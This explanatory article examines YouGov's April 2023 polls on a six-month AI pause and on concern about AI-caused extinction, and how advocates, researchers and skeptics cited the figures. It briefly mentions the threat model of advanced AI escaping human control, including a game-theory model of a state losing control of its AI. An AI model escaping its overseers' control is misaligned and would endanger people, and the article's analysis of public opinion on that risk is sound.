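# How Taylor Orth's YouGov polls on AI risk were cited in the AI safety debate

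## What did YouGov ask Americans about AI in April 2023, and what did they answer?

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov ran two surveys asking Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. In the first survey, 69% supported a pause and 46% were concerned about extinction. Some AI researchers think machines more capable than people could escape human control and wipe out humanity, while others find the idea far-fetched. People on both sides later cited the two numbers.

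YouGov ran the polls in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In the letter, dated 22 March and usually known as the pause letter, FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, earlier that month. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It did not ask for a halt to AI development in general. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, though the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

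The letter's signers included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, five days before YouGov's first poll.

Taylor Orth and Carl Bialik wrote YouGov's main article on the subject, published on 14 April. Orth, a sociologist with a doctorate from Stanford, directs YouGov's survey data journalism. Bialik is its US politics editor and vice president of data science. They reported the second poll in full and revisited the first, which YouGov had published as a daily poll without an author's name.

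### How YouGov finds its respondents

YouGov keeps a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys online. It recruits them through advertising and partnerships with websites, and gives them points they can exchange for small sums of money. Pollsters call this an opt-in panel because members choose to join. It differs from a probability sample, which YouGov defines in its *Methodology* as one in which everyone has an equal chance of selection.

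YouGov often begins with matching to make such a panel resemble the country. According to YouGov (2026), it draws a random "target sample" from the population and then, for each person in that sample, searches the panel for one or more members who are similar on a large set of recorded characteristics. These matched members answer the survey. For the second April poll, the target sample came from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey of the population.

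After collecting the answers, the pollster weights them. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but only a tenth of the respondents, the pollster gives each of them double weight and reduces the weight of everyone else. YouGov weights its daily polls by age, gender, race, education and political party. For the second April poll, it also used voter registration, turnout in the 2020 election and presidential vote. Neither list includes how much a person knows about AI or uses it, and YouGov warns that weighting cannot correct for characteristics it leaves out. The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from interviewing some people rather than others, so it does not account for this problem either.

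### The first poll

On most weekdays YouGov puts at least one set of three topical questions, called the Daily Questions, to a large sample of panelists. Visitors to the website can also answer and watch a running tally, but YouGov leaves them out of the final figures. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a study of American attitudes to AI, lists two of the April items in its bibliography as Daily Questions. YouGov conducted and published the first poll on a single day, 3 April. The sample was 20,810 US adults, at least ten times what YouGov typically aims for in a survey of the general population.

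YouGov first asked how likely it is that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. In the results, 27% said this was very likely, 30% somewhat likely, 14% not very likely and 9% not likely at all, while 15% were unsure (YouGov, 2023). According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), the remaining 6% thought AI was already more intelligent.

YouGov next told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking researchers to halt work on certain large AI systems for six months or longer, out of fear of "profound risks to society and humanity." It then asked whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development." The wording did not mention GPT-4 or a government moratorium, and it gave no argument against a pause, as commentators soon pointed out. Among respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause,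 28% somewhat supported one, 9% were somewhat opposed, 4% were strongly opposed, and 18% were not sure.

The extinction question came last. YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, about "the possibility" of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth." Here 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not concerned at all, while 13% were not sure. (The figures add up to 99% because of rounding.)

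Most of the 69% who supported a pause did so strongly (41% strongly, 28% less strongly), and 13% opposed it. Most of the 46% who were concerned about extinction were only mildly concerned (27% mildly, 19% strongly), and 40% were not concerned.

YouGov has since repeated the extinction question. The two answers expressing concern totaled 43% among 1,989 adults in November 2023, and 36% in a late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported.

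### The second poll

The first poll drew comment in the press and on social media, and YouGov used some of it to design a follow-up. One issue was the order of the questions. Before respondents reached the extinction question, they had already considered machines smarter than people and had just read about "profound risks." Earlier questions can change how people answer later ones, which survey researchers call a question-order effect. The other issue was that YouGov asked how concerned people were about extinction without first asking whether they thought AI could end humanity at all.

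For the new poll, which ran online from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question after the extinction questions. It now began by asking respondents how likely the end of humanity was within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and then how concerned they were about it, whatever the cause. AI came up only after that, as one of nine possible causes of extinction. YouGov had compiled the list from several sources, including answers to an open-ended question in an earlier poll.

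YouGov also screened respondents before asking how concerned they were. People first rated how likely AI was to end humanity, and those who chose "impossible" were not asked to rate their concern. Surveying adult citizens instead of all adults was a smaller change, since the two populations largely overlap. The margin of error was about 3 points.

This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again totaling 46%. One in ten thought it impossible that AI would end the human race. YouGov calculated the 46% as a share of the whole sample, including people who skipped the question; among those who rated their concern, the share would be about 51%. AI Impacts puts the unconcerned at 47%, up from 40% in the first poll. The 47% probably includes the 10% who answered "impossible."

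The second poll covered nine threats, so its AI figures can be compared with those for other threats. The table shows the share of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned about each threat, and the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Orth and Bialik reported all of the concern figures and most of the likelihood figures. The likelihood figures for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid come from a radio station's summary of the poll, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

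| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 50% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth among the nine threats by concern and seventh by likelihood. It was the only one that more people were concerned about than thought likely, although the two-point gap is smaller than the margin of error. The share who thought an act of God likely was 20 points higher than the share who were concerned about it. One in ten respondents was at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats, and 17% were concerned about none.

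When asked a general question at the start of the survey, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, a lower share than for the question about AI. Taken literally this is odd, since anyone concerned about AI ending the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending from any cause. Orth and Bialik attribute this to the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than the broader event that includes it. In their view, naming a cause makes people more likely to report concern, even with the screening step in place.

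Quite apart from AI, about half of respondents (51%) thought the end of humanity was at least somewhat likely within the next thousand years, and 18% thought so for the next ten years.

Adults under 30 were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity (60% and 30%). The age gap was nearly the same for extinction in general (62% and 29%), but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war. Concern about AI was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never used them (37%). These two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%).

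### Three versions of the pause question

YouGov also used the second poll to test the wording of the pause question. It randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions, so any sizable difference between the groups' answers would likely be due to the wording rather than to who was in each group.

The bare version contained only the question, with no mention of the letter. The original version repeated the 3 April text, which described the technology leaders and their fears. For the balanced version, YouGov added to that text a sentence about unnamed critics who thought the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with "enormous social and economic benefits."

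| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 57% | 22% |
| Original | 61% | 19% |
| Balanced | 60% | 20% |

Orth and Bialik concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested." That conclusion comes from comparing groups of roughly 330 people each, if YouGov divided the sample evenly.

The difference between the two polls was larger. With the original wording, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it on 3 April, compared with 61% and 19% about a week later. Orth and Bialik noted that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, when support may have been strongest. But the second poll also moved the pause question within the survey and used a different, much smaller sample, so it is unclear from these results why support fell.

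Other reports of the second poll differ slightly from the article. AI Impacts gives the bare version as 58% support and 23% opposition, each one point higher than in the article. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that polled Americans on the same subject that month, gives the range across YouGov's versions as 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition. Rounding is the most likely cause, since adding two rounded percentages can give a total one point different from adding them first and then rounding. The exact figure is in YouGov's topline document, the table of overall results for each question, which Rethink Priorities links to.

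## Who cited the figures, and what were they used to show?

People who want governments to regulate AI have used polls like YouGov's to argue that worry about AI is widespread. They say governments have a mandate to act because many AI researchers and the public are alarmed. They treat the researchers' alarm as evidence that the danger is real, and the public's alarm as evidence that voters will support politicians who respond.

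Soon after the first poll, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety sent out *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, in which it wrote that the American public, AI researchers and the leaders of AI labs were all worried. It cited YouGov's 46% as evidence about the public. For researchers, it cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher. For the labs, it quoted executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us." It concluded that many people were "calling for regulation."

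The Center mentioned none of the poll's caveats, such as how mild most of the concern was or what respondents had read just before the question. It also did not cite the 69% who supported a pause. To show that Americans wanted regulation, it cited a Monmouth University poll in which 55% favored a federal agency to oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Monmouth's question was better suited to that purpose. YouGov's did not say who would impose the pause, so a respondent could support one without wanting the government involved.

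### Researchers and reporters

By 5 April, two days after the first poll, people who follow AI risk were sharing it online with both 46% and 69% in the headline. They also shared a warning that the wording of the pause question might have influenced the answers.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, kept the warning in its list of surveys, noting after the 69% that respondents answered "after reading a pro-pause message." Its later summary of the year's polling, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), omits the 69% and gives the second poll's 58% instead, next to four other results on a pause. The group concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. It also left out the 46% and called survey results on extinction risk "striking but misleading" because the answers vary so much with how the question is framed.

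*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* used YouGov's 46% as a benchmark. The researchers asked their own sample YouGov's extinction question and found that 51.5% were concerned, which they called "moderately higher." They said they could not test whether the difference was statistically significant because they lacked detailed information on YouGov's results.

The magazine Reason reported that almost 70% of respondents had endorsed a pause, but didn't mention what they had read before answering. The radio station 98 Rock used the second poll to list what might end humanity.

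### The 43% in a paper on an AI moratorium

Three years later, the game-theory paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cited the polls. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work) could be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with FLI. The paper credits both with reviewing and editing, and other authors with the original draft.

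In the model, two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing safely is worth less, depending on how large the winner's advantage is. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which does harm C to both states. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but risks a catastrophe, so the best choice depends on how large C is.

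For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give a threshold of about 1.6. A state does better to pause if it considers losing control more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, provided that its rival also pauses. If the rival keeps racing, the threshold rises to about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, which matters because states act on what they believe. They cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as evidence. Polling data, they write, suggest that concern extends "well beyond the research community." They include a 2023 YouGov poll in which, they report, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.

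Roussel and colleagues cite Orth and Bialik's April 2023 article for YouGov. In that article, the figure for AI is 46%, and 43% is the share concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. The simplest explanation is that they copied the wrong number, but they may have meant to cite YouGov's November 2023 poll, which did find 43% for AI. YouGov (2025), to which Bialik and Orth contributed, also gives a figure of 43%, but from a June 2025 poll. The error is small and makes concern about AI look slightly lower than it was in the article they cite.

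Roussel and colleagues also write that about 60% supported the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) 2023 call for a six-month pause. They cite FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which contains no figure for that proposal. Its closest figure is the 64% who, in a 2025 survey, wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The 60% probably comes from YouGov's second poll, where support was near that level in all three versions of the question. If so, they chose a more cautious figure than the 69%, but their claim still went beyond YouGov's question, which did not ask about FLI's specific demand.

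How Roussel and colleagues use the numbers is a bigger problem than their references. They need evidence that worry is growing, and figures from a single year cannot show that. The FLI page they cite includes a later YouGov result that points the other way, with 37% of respondents concerned about AI causing extinction in March 2025. A poll of citizens also cannot show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against winning a race. They concede part of this, writing that public concern does not necessarily lead to a change in policy.

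### Did FLI and PauseAI rely on YouGov's April polls?

YouGov ran the polls in response to FLI's letter, but in the cases on record, FLI used other polls.

In May 2023 Reuters asked Landon Klein, FLI's director of US policy, to comment on a new survey by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. Of the 4,415 adults surveyed, 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Klein compared the moment to the beginning of the nuclear era and said that public perception was "consistent with the need to take action," according to Ars Technica's *Poll* (2023). He was using the survey to argue that there was a public mandate for action.

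The 61% from Reuters/Ipsos and YouGov's 46% measure different things. According to AI Impacts, the Reuters/Ipsos respondents agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future." Someone who thinks this is possible but very unlikely could agree without being at all concerned. Ars Technica separately cautioned that "AI" means different things to different people, and noted that it had not seen the poll's methodology.

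Jones's *Progress on the EU AI Act!* (2023), FLI's newsletter from the end of that month, lists four topics at the top, none of them a poll.

By October 2025 FLI had its own survey, for which the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts, and "superhuman" AI, which significantly exceeds the best of them. The second description, reproduced in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks." In it, respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks.

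In the results, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, including 30% who chose "never." Separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the public's preference for strong oversight "signals a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders." It supported this conclusion with polls by Quinnipiac University, the Pew Research Center and YouGov, though the YouGov poll it cited was the one from March 2025.

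FLI's survey fits FLI's policy better than YouGov's pause question does, because its questions were specifically about advanced AI and about making a pause conditional on safety. But respondents could back several approaches at once, so supporting a pause did not mean preferring it. In Bryson Gillette's ranking, regulating AI like software drew more support than an immediate pause, a result FLI's summary leaves out.

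Roussel and colleagues say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates FLI's 64% figure on superintelligence. That poll was more than two years older, and the 61% they cite from it is about whether AI poses risks to humanity, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

PauseAI, a campaign group that seeks an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, collects polls on a web page titled *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. A 2024 copy of the page does not include YouGov's 69%, but it does include a figure that is easy to mistake for it, 69.1% in favor of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The 69.1% comes from the Sentience Institute, the research organization whose survey also supplied the 51.5% on extinction.

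The same survey's 69% appears in Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023), which makes the argument for a mandate at length. It presents the experts' warnings, then the public's answers, and tells policymakers that people "want more, significantly more, guardrails in place." The writer admits to some shock at the results, having assumed that worries about AI risk were still relatively fringe. A reader who remembered only "69% for a six-month pause" could easily mistake this for a citation of YouGov.

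### The AI Policy Institute's poll

PauseAI's page does credit YouGov with another result, that 72% of Americans want AI to slow down and 8% want it to speed up. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that advocates caution about AI. AIPI published the results that August, when it launched.

A client that commissions a poll has a say in what the pollster asks and can choose which answers to publicize. AI Impacts describes AIPI as a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and notes that respondents read brief arguments before answering many of the questions. YouGov's April polls had no such outside client.

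The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that YouGov had conducted the poll and AIPI had commissioned it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people's opinions around an event at Harvard, also names both organizations. For comparison, it cites the poll's finding that 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item, mentions only YouGov, calling the survey "a new poll from YouGov".

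AIPI's announcement, preserved in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), pairs 72% of voters who wanted to slow AI down with 8% who wanted to speed it up. PauseAI cites the same pair. The two figures seem to come from different questions. In AI Impacts' list, 82% of voters chose going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On a separate question, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 12% wanted to go faster. Humanist Perspectives gives 82% and 8%.

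The announcement also contains two figures for the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event: 83% at the top and 86% in the list of findings. AI Impacts' breakdown adds up to 86%, but PauseAI's page has 83%. These errors are too small to change anyone's conclusion, but they show how a mistake in a press release can spread.

A less prominent result from the same poll is more relevant to whether governments have a mandate to impose a pause. AIPI had YouGov ask about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research," and 49% were in favor, with 25% against. That is a plurality, 20 points below the large majority of 69% in YouGov's first poll. The mention of legal enforcement may not explain the gap, because the two questions also differ in other ways, and AIPI's sample consisted of voters while YouGov's covered all adults. The Benton Institute's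 list of findings does not include this result.

### Appeals to lawmakers

AIPI aimed its poll at policymakers from the start. In the announcement, it told them to legislate on AI risks "if they don't want to be behind the curve." Its executive director told The Hill that Americans "want policymakers to step in."

Advocates were still using the poll in April 2026, when the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. The group warned that any lawmaker aligned with the AI industry was "on the wrong side of public opinion." Among dozens of results, it listed AIPI's finding of 72% support for slowing down AI, crediting both YouGov and AIPI and linking to The Hill's report, and FLI's finding of 64% support for an immediate pause.

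In the memo, Public Citizen made its case to lawmakers largely with polls about jobs, children's use of chatbots, deepfakes, distrust of technology companies and the right of states to pass their own AI laws. The memo does not include either of YouGov's April 2023 polls or any figure on human extinction.

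## Do the figures show that the public shares experts' concern?

Citing the April 2023 polls as proof of public alarm assumes that people would have answered much the same way if YouGov had worded its questions differently. This is roughly true for the pause. More people supported a pause than opposed it in every version of the question YouGov tried, and other pollsters also found more support than opposition, though usually by a smaller margin than 69% to 13%. The finding that 46% were concerned about extinction is harder to interpret, because it is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

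### Did the wording create the support for a pause?

Critics thought the first poll pushed people toward support by describing the letter's signers and their fears without mentioning anyone who disagreed. That is plausible, because many respondents probably knew little about AI. When YouGov asked Americans in March 2024 how much they knew about it, half answered "not much" or "nothing at all."

Orth and Bialik replied that wording had little effect, because when YouGov tested three versions of the question, support ranged only from 57% with the bare question to 61% with the original text about the letter.

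The experiment was too small to show that. Each version went to about 333 people. When 60% of a group that size support something, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 333), or about 2.7 percentage points. For the difference between two such groups, it is about 3.8 points. By convention, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so here it would have to exceed roughly 7 points.

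Chance could easily have produced the experiment's largest difference, which was 4 points, but the results are also consistent with the letter text having raised support by as much as 11 points. Weighting makes the estimates less precise. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 people, the margin of error is 3.8 points after an adjustment for weighting, compared with 3.0 under the textbook formula. If weighting had a similar effect in April 2023, the threshold for a statistically significant difference was closer to 10 points than to 7.

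So the experiment rules out only a large wording effect. Still, 57% backed a pause without reading any of the letter's text, which counters the strongest version of the criticism, that the text created the majority.

Wording cannot explain the fall from 69% to 61% between the two polls, because both groups read the same text. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because it would rarely produce a drop of more than 5 points (perhaps 7, allowing for weighting). Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second poll, because the first was so large.

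The remaining differences between the polls are the timing, the samples and the order of the questions. The new order could have increased support for a pause, because respondents to the second poll had just rated nine ways humanity might end. But many of them had rated nuclear weapons and world war as more worrying than AI, which may have made pausing AI seem less urgent.

### What other pollsters found about a pause

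Later that April, Rethink Priorities ran its own version of the poll. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) say they tried to reduce the pressure on respondents by writing that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and by adding the opposing view of other technology leaders. They questioned 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. They estimated opinion within demographic groups and weighted each group's estimate by its share of the population.

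In the Rethink Priorities poll, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. The neutral option probably also lowered support, since YouGov's respondents could only take a side or say they were not sure. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's second poll and 84% in its first.

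In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), 69.1% were in favor, almost exactly the same share as in YouGov's first poll. Estimates of support in 2023 therefore ranged from about half to more than two thirds, and even the lowest was twice the opposition.

However, people could support a pause because they worry about jobs or fraud rather than extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the oldest respondents appeared to be the most supportive of a pause, although belief that AI could cause extinction declined with age. Women were more supportive than men but more doubtful that AI would ever surpass human intelligence. People who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely tended to favor a pause, but so did people who expected AI to do more harm than good in general.

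### What does it mean to be "concerned" about extinction?

Critics also suspected that the questions YouGov asked before the one on extinction had inflated the 46% figure. YouGov changed those questions in its second poll and got 46% again, which suggests that they hadn't. The survey firm Conjointly asked the same extinction question and, according to YouGov, got similar results. The new questions about the end of humanity could have raised concern by as much as removing the old ones lowered it, but that would be a coincidence.

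The meaning of people's answers is less clear. Elsey and Moss point out that a respondent could have been reporting how probable extinction seemed, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or some mixture. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a million could still answer "very concerned" because extinction would be dreadful. Another person might think it quite likely in the distant future and not worry about it.

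People also seem to express more concern about extinction when a poll names a cause. Orth and Bialik noted this when fewer people were concerned about extinction from any cause (43%) than from AI (46%). The gap was much wider for nuclear weapons (66%). If naming nuclear weapons can add 23 points, naming AI may have added a good many too. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below the 45% for AI alone in spring 2026, though those two polls had different respondents.

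The makeup of YouGov's panel may also have pushed the figure up a little. Concern was 63% among frequent users of AI tools and 37% among people who never used them, and YouGov does not weight its results for AI use. If the panel had 10 percentage points too many frequent users and 10 too few people who never used AI, the overall figure would be 2.6 points too high.

Elsey and Moss split "concern" into separate questions about likelihood and worry, and their results look much less alarming:

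| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |
| Worry little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life | 72% |

In YouGov's second poll, by contrast, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. YouGov set no time limit on that question, so its respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer, which probably attracted some people who would have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

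Respondents could choose only one cause, and 42% chose nuclear war, so the 4% excludes anyone who thought AI was the second most likely cause. Elsey and Moss acknowledge that they had no comparable figure for daily worry about other issues. Perhaps few people spend much of the day worrying about pandemics either.

They also asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, to check whether people were hiding their views for fear of looking foolish. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. That could mean that some people understated their own belief, or that they overestimated everyone else's.

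### Opinions made up on the spot

Survey researchers call an answer a pseudo-opinion when the respondent had no view before being asked and made one up on the spot. People rarely like to admit that they have no opinion, and tick-boxes make it easy to give one. Such answers depend heavily on the question's wording and predict little about how people will vote. Elsey and Moss call their own results preliminary and say the answers may include pseudo-opinions, since the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents.

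Later polls suggest that many people would accept either of two opposing statements about AI, depending on which one the pollster put to them. Android Central (2025) reported on a YouGov survey for Yahoo in which 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence." In YouGov's own poll five months later, 54% thought that AI would probably become more intelligent than people or already was. Opinion could have changed between the two polls, but that seems less likely.

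People may sincerely hold an opinion about an issue without caring much about it. Political scientists call the importance people attach to an issue its salience. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. In the full sample, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% thought extinction possible but didn't rank AI that highly. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and that their opinions can then change quickly.

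Even if most people have no settled view on most policies, a poll can still show which way they lean once someone raises the subject. Support for a pause exceeded opposition across question wordings, survey companies and all the demographic groups that Rethink Priorities examined, which would be unlikely if the answers were pure noise. This agreement is weaker evidence if every pollster nudged people the same way, as the word "pause" may have done, since it is a mild word for stopping something. The polls agree less about attitudes to AI in general. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the evidence as mixed, with the balance between concern and optimism varying from survey to survey.

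### Has concern about extinction grown since 2023?

YouGov has kept asking the extinction question. The table shows the share of respondents who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date of poll | Concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | 1,000 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| March 2024 | 39% | 1,073 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
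| March 2025 | 37% | 1,132 |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by about a fifth in the year and a half after the pause letter and then recovered. YouGov noted that the 36% in late 2024 was lower than in April 2023, and YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. The margins of error are about 4 points, so most differences between consecutive polls could be due to chance, but the fall to 36% and the return to 45% are too large for that. The share who were very concerned also fell and then partly recovered, from 19% in the first poll to 14% in March 2025 and 18% in spring 2026.

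The polls are not perfectly comparable because the questions came in a different order. In the published results for March 2024, the extinction question comes straight after one about AI becoming more intelligent than people. In those for 2025 and 2026, respondents had first been asked about a long list of harms, from deepfakes to weapons. Still, AI improved rapidly throughout these years, so slower progress is very unlikely to have caused the dip in 2024. Fading publicity is a more likely cause.

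The national figure also does not show a new political divide. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published later in 2026, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Concern had since risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates became less concerned, this would put the national figure above its 2023 level.

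*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released in September after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." This is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure from the spring, but the gap doesn't measure how much concern rose in those six months. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is a weaker idea than the end of the human race, and only 2% of its respondents gave no answer, while 18% of YouGov's were unsure.

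### How does the public compare with experts?

In late 2023 AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Their answers, like the public's, varied with the question's wording. Depending on the version they saw, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and the median answer was 5% or 10%.

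The similarity between the public's 46% and these percentages doesn't show that the two groups agree. The 46% counts people who chose a word for how they felt, while AI Impacts' figures count people whose estimate passed a threshold. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% is not included in the 38% to 51%, but might well be very concerned about a 5% chance of everyone dying.

Questions about likelihood allow a fairer comparison, and some of them make the public look more pessimistic than the researchers. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% thinks extinction is unlikely, whereas 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, only 22% thought this was at least moderately likely. Nobody knows what percentage respondents had in mind when they chose "moderately likely," so these answers don't show which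 group is more worried.

The public may also be concerned for different reasons than experts. Researchers who fear extinction usually expect AI to become far more capable than people and escape human control. Between April 2023 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people or would probably become so fell from 63% to 54%, yet concern about extinction was about the same at both dates. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

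Experts and the public have responded to the same claim at least once. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement (the CAIS statement) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In the AI Policy Institute's poll that summer, 70% of voters agreed with the statement.

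This is better evidence of shared concern than the 46%, but neither the signers nor the voters had to say how likely extinction was, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. The signers volunteered, so their number does not show what share of experts agrees. In AI Impacts' survey, about half or more of the researchers put the chance below 10%, whichever wording of the question they saw.

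## How did skeptics of AI risk respond?

Few skeptics responded directly to YouGov's April 2023 polls. Reason magazine cited the support for a pause but argued that the fear behind it was misplaced. Most others responded to the pause letter, the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 or surveys run by campaigners, though much of what they wrote would also apply to YouGov's figures.

### Are people just afraid of new technology?

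Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* cited the "almost 70 percent" who endorsed a pause alongside the Reuters/Ipsos poll and a survey of 119 people at a Yale summit for chief executives. In that survey, 42% thought AI could "destroy humanity" within five to ten years. Reason replied that technological change has produced such reactions for centuries, and it disputed none of the numbers.

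James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Reason magazine that people find it easier to imagine a machine taking an existing job than making a worker more productive or creating a new kind of work. He also complained that too much of society assumes AI will be dangerous. Reason blamed that assumption partly on science fiction such as *The Terminator*. The economist Robin Hanson said that few people fear a new toaster, but that they get "much more scared" when a technology threatens to change society fundamentally, as with genetic engineering and nuclear energy.

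Reason concluded that Americans worry mainly about jobs, and that blocking AI would also block the jobs and growth it could bring. For the first point, it cited a 2022 survey by the company Tidio. Asked to name the least important worry about AI, 52% of respondents chose AI taking over the world and only 5% chose AI taking jobs. That fits Reason's account, but YouGov did not ask people why they wanted a pause, so its poll can't show how many of the 69% who supported one had jobs in mind.

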